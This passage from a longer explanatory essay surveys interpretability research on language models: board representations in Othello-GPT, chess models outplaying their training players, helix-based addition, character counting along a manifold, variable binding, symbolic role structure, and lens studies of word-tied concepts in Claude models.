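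They then trained probes to predict the board from the hidden states. The best ones got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers also edited the hidden states until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average it made 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

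These probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state, as *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", from the view of the player to move, instead of black or white. This encoding is efficient for a model that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule then works for both.

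A later study, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the model probably works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each for a small area, rather than one general procedure. A commenter replied that this might be close to the best possible method for a network of this design.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a more serious criticism by Keyon Vafa and colleagues of a version trained on championship games. That version allowed a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have the problem with identical boards. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, so limited and uniform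 data may partly explain these failures.

Newer results support the main finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence of an internal board. Cao and colleagues report that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% during the game. The earlier 0.01% counts only the model's top choice, so the two figures are compatible.

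*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) helps explain why Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but not all of it equally well. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so learning to predict the next move doesn't directly train the model to represent them. But training can still do so indirectly, in two ways. The model can use hidden states from earlier positions in the text to make later predictions, so errors in those predictions also change what it computes at the earlier positions. It also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues measured both effects in Othello-GPT and found that it represented the irrelevant squares, but less accurately than the others.

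### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can predict well without learning the process as a person would describe it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

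This is evidence against the idea that prediction always uncovers the underlying causes. It also counts against the idea that prediction leads to human thinking, since the model didn't arrive at the physics humans use either.

Ordinary transformers can look back at every earlier token, so training puts little pressure on them to keep a compact summary of the situation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds such pressure with a method called NextLat. During training, a small extra network must predict the model's next hidden state from the current one and the next token.

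They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction are both perfect, the hidden state must be a belief state. The current hidden state gives the probabilities for the next token. Combined with that token, it also gives the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities for the token after that. Repeating these steps gives the probability of every possible continuation, so the hidden state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next.

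The researchers compared NextLat with ordinary training and with training a model to predict several tokens at once. One test used random taxi routes in Manhattan. In another, Countdown, the model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 because 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24.

| | Next token only | Several tokens | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
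| Top choice is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Countdown problems solved | 33% | 57% | 59% |
| Average on standard language tests | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

All three models look perfect on legal turns, so that test can't show which has the best map. NextLat did best overall, but predicting several tokens gave much of the same benefit. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the gain was small and next-token prediction got slightly worse. NextLat clearly helps in small worlds with fixed rules, but there is much less evidence that it helps with ordinary text.

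### Playing better than the teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The training included no board positions and no reward for winning.

A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450 to 1,500, and one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Both reached these ratings only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks from the model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move.

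A model that imitates players can outperform them for a reason similar to a majority vote. Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose one of six bad moves, 10% each. A model that imitates them exactly does the same. If it instead always picks its most likely move, it finds the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, exact imitation can never beat the best player in the data, but sampling at a low temperature, which favors the most likely moves, can.

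A chess model that picks the most common human move can outplay the people it learned from only if they make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the model will always fall for it too. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that stronger players vary less in their moves, and they did find less variety in those games. But the other two models also stopped near 1,500, so that may have been the limit for such a small model.

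Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. The gain is real, but it comes from combining human play, and the players already made each good move fairly often.

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter argued that a model trained on human chess games would always lose to a dedicated chess program, because it would learn to play like a human. Another replied that texts often give the outcome first, so if the training records named the winner before the moves, starting a new record with "White wins" could lead to superhuman play. That seems too optimistic, because the games White wins in those records are still between humans, and an accurate model would predict that Black blunders.

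### Learning from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning can train a model to earn a high score instead of to predict human text. It works best when a program can check the answers, as with a number, a piece of code or a formal proof. Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times and gets it right once. In a common version of the method, the right answer scores 1 and the others score 0. The algorithm subtracts the average, 0.01, so the successful attempt counts as +0.99 and each failure as −0.01. Training makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures slightly less likely.

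A successful method earns the same score whether it comes from a textbook or is one that no person would think of, so human text no longer limits how well the model can do.

Human text still affects where the model starts. If all 100 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. It can only build on solutions that it already finds sometimes, and at first those come from what it learned by predicting text. As it improves, it can begin to solve problems that it used to fail every time. The method also depends on the checker, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets full marks. If people rate the answers instead, their judgement may become the new limit.

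DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, starting with the rules and playing against itself. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Comparing it with their own models isn't entirely fair, because AlphaZero also searches through possible future moves before it plays.

Language models have since produced results that they can't have copied from their training text, because nobody had written them down. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved his conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

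We can't tell from the result how much reinforcement learning contributed, or whether the model thought in an unfamiliar way. The model may have combined known methods much as a mathematician would. The mathematicians who verified the proof could follow its steps, but those steps may not show how the model found it.

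## Is the processing inside a language model symbolic?

A proof written by a language model consists of symbols, regardless of how the model produced it. To find out whether the model also uses something like symbols internally, researchers have to examine its hidden states.

Symbolic processing needs discrete parts that keep the same identity wherever they occur, and rules that combine those parts according to their form. In column addition, for example, a pupil adds 27 and 38 by adding 7 and 8, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding 1, 2 and 3. The 7 in 27 is the same digit as the 7 in 47, and the pupil can follow the rules without thinking about quantities. Similarly, in logic, anyone may conclude "P" from "P and Q", whatever P stands for.

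*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classical view in cognitive science that the mind reasons this way. It adds that nothing in the design or training of language models explicitly encourages them to do the same. A hidden state consists of numbers that can vary by degrees, with no slot for a digit or for P.

### "John loves Mary"

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematicity was a serious problem for neural networks as models of the mind. Systematicity means that a mind that can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Symbolic systems have it automatically, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. A network that learns statistical regularities might learn one and not the other. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the argument, either networks lack systematicity, or they have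 it only because they implement a symbolic system. In the second case, the network would only be the hardware that runs the symbolic system.

Critics of neural networks have since made almost the opposite complaint. The linguist Noam Chomsky has objected that language models learn impossible languages as well as real ones and therefore reveal nothing about language. The blog post *LLMs and Human Cognition* argues that both this objection and the earlier one assume that people learn and use language by forming and testing explicit hypotheses.

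The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way out of the dilemma, also in 1988. He argued that symbols approximately describe activity spread across a network. The description can be very good and can explain what the network does, but it never matches the network exactly.

Smolensky had shown a year earlier how vectors could keep such thoughts apart. Suppose John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so the sum loses the difference. But suppose the roles have vectors too, with (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. Multiplying each number for a person by each number for their role gives four numbers:

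- "John loves Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 0) for John as lover plus (0, 0, 0, 1) for Mary as loved, which makes (1, 0, 0, 1).
- "Mary loves John" is (0, 0, 1, 0) plus (0, 1, 0, 0), which makes (0, 1, 1, 0).

In this small example, each number has an obvious meaning. With longer vectors that point in arbitrary directions, every person and role affects every number, and the result looks like noise to a human reader. A network can still use simple arithmetic to recover who fills which role. This shows that vectors can represent symbolic structure, but researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether its vectors do.

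### Adding by turning a dial

Addition is a good test because the symbolic method is familiar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

The researchers found that the hidden states for numbers lie roughly on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Numbers increase steadily along one direction and repeat around four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, so that circle records the last digit.

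To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles. Each unit on the circle of 10 is a turn of 36 degrees:

- 27 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees.
- 38 is at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees.
- Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

On the circle of 100, where each unit is 3.6 degrees, the same sum gives 97.2 + 136.8 = 234 degrees, the position of 65. The other circles are still useful because 65 and 66 are only 3.6 degrees apart on this one, so a little noise could confuse them, while on the circle of 10 they are 36 degrees apart. The steady climb can distinguish 65 from 165, which have the same position on both circles.

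The hidden states contain coordinates, not angles, and adding the coordinates of two angles doesn't give the coordinates of their sum. A formula from school trigonometry gives the first coordinate: cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. On the circle of 10, 27 has the coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 38 has (0.31, −0.95). The first coordinate of the sum is therefore (−0.31 × 0.31) − (−0.95 × −0.95), or about −1. The matching formula for the sine gives 0 for the second coordinate, and the point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees.

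Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The attention part of each layer has several heads, which search earlier positions separately. Some heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and the feed-forward parts of later layers turn that helix into scores for the answer.

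To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem and then restored the hidden state for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only what the helix captured, which takes nine numbers, raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a summary using the nine directions in which the states varied most. Erasing the helix from the hidden state did about as much damage as erasing the whole state.

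This is strong evidence that the models use the helix to add, but weaker evidence that they rotate it. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so their trigonometric formula for it is a hypothesis. The helix also captured less of what mattered for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5. Models that read each digit as a separate token, such as Gemma-2-9B, must add somewhat differently.

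Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models do arithmetic with many simple rules in individual neurons and no definite algorithm. This may be partly compatible with the account in which models represent numbers as positions on circles, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is also responding to a position on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers.

If the helix account is right, the model adds numbers without working column by column or carrying a 1, and the curve it uses to represent them has points between 27 and 28. Human notation has probably still shaped the process, because circles with periods of 10 and 100 are useful to a system that has to read and write decimal numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are themselves a kind of helix, with a circle for each digit. They suggest that models use circles because circles are more accurate than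 a single scale, which is also why people prefer digits to slide rules.

### Counting characters along a curve

Source code and old emails often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but its tokens don't include one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. A manifold is a curve or surface, here one in the space of hidden states.

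In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the text is about element 50 instead, "tin" fits. The model works this out in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the length of the line so far. Roughly, each head multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short ones. Their combined estimate is better than that of any single head.
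2. The resulting hidden states lie along a twisting curve, with a place for each count from 1 to 150. The curve takes up six dimensions. The width of earlier lines lies on a similar curve.
3. Other heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, which together show how many characters are left.
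4. The space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

The curve is a compromise between two alternatives. A straight line would be simpler, but multiplying two positions on it to compare them would give a result that keeps growing, with no natural point at which to break. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would use up too much space.

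When the researchers erased the six dimensions, predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. Replacing the average vector for one count with the vector for another could switch the predicted line break on or off. Inserting "@@" into the example created a kind of optical illusion, disrupting the prediction although the line stayed the same length. Records of code changes use "@@" as a marker, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to the start of a line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

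This process is more like judging a distance by eye than counting. Probes that read the count from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. A symbolic counter can also make mistakes, but it wouldn't store an imprecise value somewhere between 40 and 45.

The same curve can also be described in a more discrete way, using features. A feature is a direction or shape in the space of hidden states that corresponds to something identifiable. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their strengths together give the position on the curve. The researchers treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They found the features first, with an automatic method, but the curve made the calculation much easier to understand.

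### Keeping track of what belongs to what

A rough estimate is often good enough for placing a line break, but a program in which x equals 7 needs the exact value. Connecting a name to its value is called variable binding. Ordinary computers do this by storing the value at an address in memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example needs something similar to connect John to his role.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs, each 17 lines long, to find the value of a variable. To find w, for example, the model might have to follow the lines w = j, j = k and k = 2 while ignoring other variables. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick a number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the chain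 of assignments, and got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

To see how the model traced variables, the researchers ran it on a copy of a program with a different starting number, then copied hidden states from that run into the original run. The position where this changed the answer moved along the chain from line to line, as if the model were looking up one variable after another. The model was using its residual stream as addressable memory. It had also kept its earlier shortcut, and often sent a number from the first line straight to the end.

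In language models trained on ordinary text, binding is less clean. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They wanted to know what a model looks for when it retrieves the answer. Their experiment used two lists:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
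|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the hidden state from the end of the second prompt into the original prompt. If that state means "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the model should answer "pie". The models used all three methods. In lists of twenty groups, place in the list was the main method near the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring places. A formula combining the three methods reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

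A memory address in a computer refers to exactly one slot. In the middle of a long list, the place signal in these models indicates only an approximate position, so it is a poor symbol there, although the other two signals were precise.

### Grammar in single units

Something like symbols might also be useful for grammar. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) collects examples of small parts of networks with specific grammatical functions. One neuron in the model RoBERTa responds to verbs in the simple past tense. An attention head in another model, BERT, connects words such as "its" to the noun they belong to, even with several words in between.

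An older translation program translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as "las partes interesadas", which means parties in general. When researchers changed the value of one neuron, the program instead produced "los partidos interesados", which is masculine and refers to political parties. Changing that one value selected a different sense of "parties" and changed the article and adjective to agree with the new noun, so the phrase remained grammatical.

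Larger groups of units can carry out a procedure. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". It finds the names, excludes the one that occurs twice and copies the other. Different attention heads carry out each step. Researchers later found the same circuit in a larger version of GPT-2, and found that parts of it were also used in a task about the colours of objects. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable sequence in Llama-3-70B. Early heads turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other, middle heads predict the next variable in the pattern, and late heads look up the token it stands for.

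Boleda argues that models combine symbolic and distributed processing because language needs both. The choice between "is" and "are" after "a student" is categorical, but no rule fully separates "fast" from "swift". Sometimes the two mix, as in "a group of students is/are crossing the street", where meaning affects the grammar. Networks can handle this range because some of their basic functions respond gradually to small inputs and almost like a switch to large ones.

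The case that models do both is persuasive, but Boleda's test for near-symbolic processing is loose. It requires a small part of the network to help cause the processing of a single linguistic property. The test concerns where processing happens, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about how parts combine. The line-length features would come close to passing a similar test for location, although they represent a quantity that varies smoothly. Smolensky's vectors would fail it because every number helps to represent every part, yet they combine as symbols should. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy. She also notes that about 90% of the attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 have more than one function, and that when researchers disabled heads in the circuit for names, others partly took over.

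### Moving an adjective inside a model

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether parts combine in the way Smolensky, a co-author, had proposed. They found this kind of structure in small networks trained to rearrange lists of letters and in seven language models. They studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, one of the seven, most closely, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar.

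For each task, the researchers chose a set of roles, such as "adjective that describes the object" or "second letter in the list called x". They then fitted vectors for the words and roles so that their combinations matched the model's hidden states as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the hidden states for the input at every layer with these combinations. The model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Accuracy was lower when they left out the roles and recorded only which words were present.

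They could also edit one part at a time. With the input "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model continued as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's position, but changing its role required editing many positions, so the model seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about word identity.

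The model might still have a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role, which would not be systematic. To test this, the researchers left some pairings out when fitting their vectors and tried to predict them from the others. The predictions were much better than chance for every task except arithmetic.

One result supports Smolensky's idea of approximation. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the hidden state at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences perfectly from GPT-OSS's own states, but 96% from the idealised combinations, which it had never seen in training. The decoder had apparently learned to rely on a regular structure that the real states contain only imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues point out that the deviations from this structure may not be just noise, because they could carry the vaguer, statistical side of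 meaning.

These results count against the view that symbols matter only outside the model. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposed that symbols are primarily tools for communication, and that inside a system they describe the activity that produces thought. In GPT-OSS, changing the part that corresponds to a symbol changed the answer, so a symbolic description captures at least something the model uses. But that experiment used short, artificial inputs and roles that the researchers supplied. It also examined how the model stores information, not the rules it uses to process that information. So the evidence is much stronger for symbol-like parts than for symbolic rules.

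### Familiar parts in unfamiliar structures

If models store words and roles separately, they should handle new combinations easily. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers trained on artificial languages almost always succeed when a known word appears in a new place within a familiar structure, but almost always fail when the structure is new, for example when phrases are nested more deeply than in training. Some of these failures came from quirks in the notation the tests used for meanings, and accuracy improved when researchers removed those quirks.

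In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with new rules it had to work out from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. Critics then showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than it had seen in training. People are not perfectly systematic either, so whether this counts as a failure of systematicity depends partly on the standard.

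McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form well-structured states only for combinations that appeared in its training data. A model could then have the right structure for every familiar sentence but lack a general rule for producing it. This would explain why both sides of the debate have good evidence. It would also mean that large models partly avoid the problem because they are trained on so much text that few structures are new to them.

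### The same machine at different levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. When a system adds 27 and 38, the first level is the fact that they make 65. At the second level, the system could use columns of digits or rotating circles. The third level is the bits in the chip. Whether the processing is symbolic can depend on the level being described.

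*Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) argues that any model that processes language correctly must, by definition, perform symbolic operations of some kind. This is reasonable as a claim about what the model computes, because its answers have to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it doesn't establish which steps the model uses. The evidence on that is mixed. Models represent numbers and line lengths with a continuous geometry, while their representations of variables and grammatical roles are closer to symbols.

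A process can also be more than memorisation without being symbolic. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together make an internal state a representation of something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, using it must make the system's behaviour reliable under small changes, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. None of these conditions requires discrete parts, so a position on a curve can be a representation, just as a symbol can.

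Every language model is a discrete machine at the level of bits, and the general limits on computation apply to it. For example, Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop. Millière and Buckner also mention proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems under particular constraints unless developers change the design or how the model runs.

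None of this implies that the limits of English constrain a language model's processing, any more than they constrain a weather simulation. The symbol-like parts researchers have found needn't correspond to single words either. "Second letter in the list called x" is a role that takes seven words to describe, and the model has no token for it. Training might still tie hidden states closely to words, but the fact that the model runs on bits can't show whether it does.

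Using vectors doesn't remove every limit of discreteness. Suppose a computer stores positions on a circle as two coordinates, each rounded to two decimal places. If the circle has a radius of 1 and holds 100 evenly spaced numbers, neighbours are about 0.06 apart and remain distinct after rounding. With 10,000 numbers, they are only about 0.0006 apart, and many would be stored with identical coordinates. More precise storage would help, as would adding circles with 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, so that each circle needs to represent only part of the answer. Written numbers work in much the same way, using several digits with only ten possible values each.

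## How closely is internal reasoning tied to words?

Training could have tied much of a model's reasoning to words, even though some of what it represents, such as a position on a circle of numbers, has no word attached to it. To test this, researchers look for words in the hidden states between input and output, then change those states and see whether the answer changes.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

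Researchers first studied this question in multilingual models, using a method called the logit lens. A logit is the score a model gives a token, and the lens applies the output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. This can work because every layer adds to the same running vector, so a direction that leads to "flower" at the end may mean something similar a few layers earlier.

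In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 2, a family of models trained mostly on English. When a model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, an English word such as "flower" typically scored highest in the middle layers, and the Chinese 花 overtook it only near the end. They suggested that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that it translates everything into English.

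Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues extended this idea to computer code, arithmetic, images and sound. Their semantic hub hypothesis holds that inputs with similar meanings end up close together in the middle layers, whatever their form. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found features that fit this account in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the features it used for smallness and for opposites were the same in all three languages. It used separate features for the language of the answer.

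*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Anthropic published in July 2026, went further by changing the English words represented inside the model. The researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, a newer kind of lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

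Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives two reasons for caution in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Words for the same thing in different languages probably have similar vectors, so a change aimed at "big" may also affect 大 directly. English tokens may also have longer vectors in the output layer, which would put them at the top of such lists more often. He still thinks the models studied probably represent things in English by default, but suspects Chinese models use a mixture.

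The evidence that languages share concepts inside a model is therefore stronger than the evidence that those concepts are English. The lenses also return separate words without grammar, so even an all-English list would not show that the model forms English sentences internally.

### From a hidden state to a list of words

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. This is less true of earlier layers, so the method becomes unreliable there. The newer Jacobian lens measures how directions change between layers and corrects for the change.

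Suppose we raise one number in a hidden state very slightly and let the model finish its calculation. The final hidden state will change at that position, and also at later positions that draw on it. Dividing each change by the size of the original one gives a rate. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, doing this for all of them gives a table of 4,096 × 4,096 rates, called a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

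J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is the hidden state at the layer of interest, and h_final is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Multiplying a hidden state by J estimates what it contributes to final states. The lens then rescales the result as the model normally would and applies the output layer to score every token.

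For example, suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers, leaving aside the rescaling. The output layer scores "table" by the first number and "spider" by the second, so the logit lens reads the state (1, 0) as "table". But suppose that raising the first number at this layer by 1 leaves the first number in the final state unchanged and raises the second by 3. Multiplying (1, 0) by J then gives (0, 3), which the Jacobian lens correctly reads as "spider".

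The averaging separates a state's general effect on what the model writes from its effect in one particular text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the representation of "spider" might mainly raise the score for "8". In other texts it would raise the scores for "web", "bite" or "Australia". Over a thousand varied passages, these particular effects should mostly average out, leaving a tendency to write "spider" at some point. For the same reason, the researchers didn't train the lens to predict the model's output. The tuned lens, an older method that is trained this way, tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer from early on.

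The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. With 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some combination of them can reproduce any hidden state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of hidden states formed by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25. If there were two dimensions, three token directions and a limit of one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the centre, and most points in the plane would lie outside it. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is what is left over.

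In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lists of words are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, they often contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. In the last few layers, they show the token the model is about to write. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

### Spiders, ants and silent steps

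One test asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was near the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

This is not very surprising, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model writes. The test of silent reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider without writing the word. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

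Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If swapping the animals had worked just because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

The researchers also asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. They measured how the model represents a concept without using the lens, for example by averaging hidden states from different prompts that imply China. They then split the result into its J-space part and the remainder and swapped each separately. The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming test and about 10 to 15% in the reasoning test, but it had most of the effect:

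| What the researchers swapped | Named the new item | Gave the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, the new item counted if it was among the model's five most likely answers. For reasoning, it had to be the most likely one. The last row shows that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to put the new concept into the J-space, since it had almost no effect when the researchers prevented this. So the model holds a lot of information about China outside the J-space, but it seems to depend on the small part tied to words to answer these questions.

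The lens also showed intermediate results in longer calculations. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. The model could also do arithmetic while writing about something else. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers, followed by "seven". The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation.

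The model can hold only a few such thoughts at once. About 25 token directions are active at a time, but many represent aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. The answer to a silent calculation appeared 95% of the time, but this fell to 72% when the model was also thinking about citrus fruits.

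### One concept, many uses

A representation is more useful for reasoning if different parts of a model can use it for different purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested this by replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", using the same swap in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The paper also reports that more parts of the network read from and write to J-space directions than to ordinary ones, in places by a factor of about a hundred.

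The same swap worked less well for other subjects. It gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Models might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or they might represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. The second explanation would fit the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, which represents a number as a position on several circles.

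### What continues without the J-space

To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of middle layers. They kept the directions for any token that was among the ten most likely to come next, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer.

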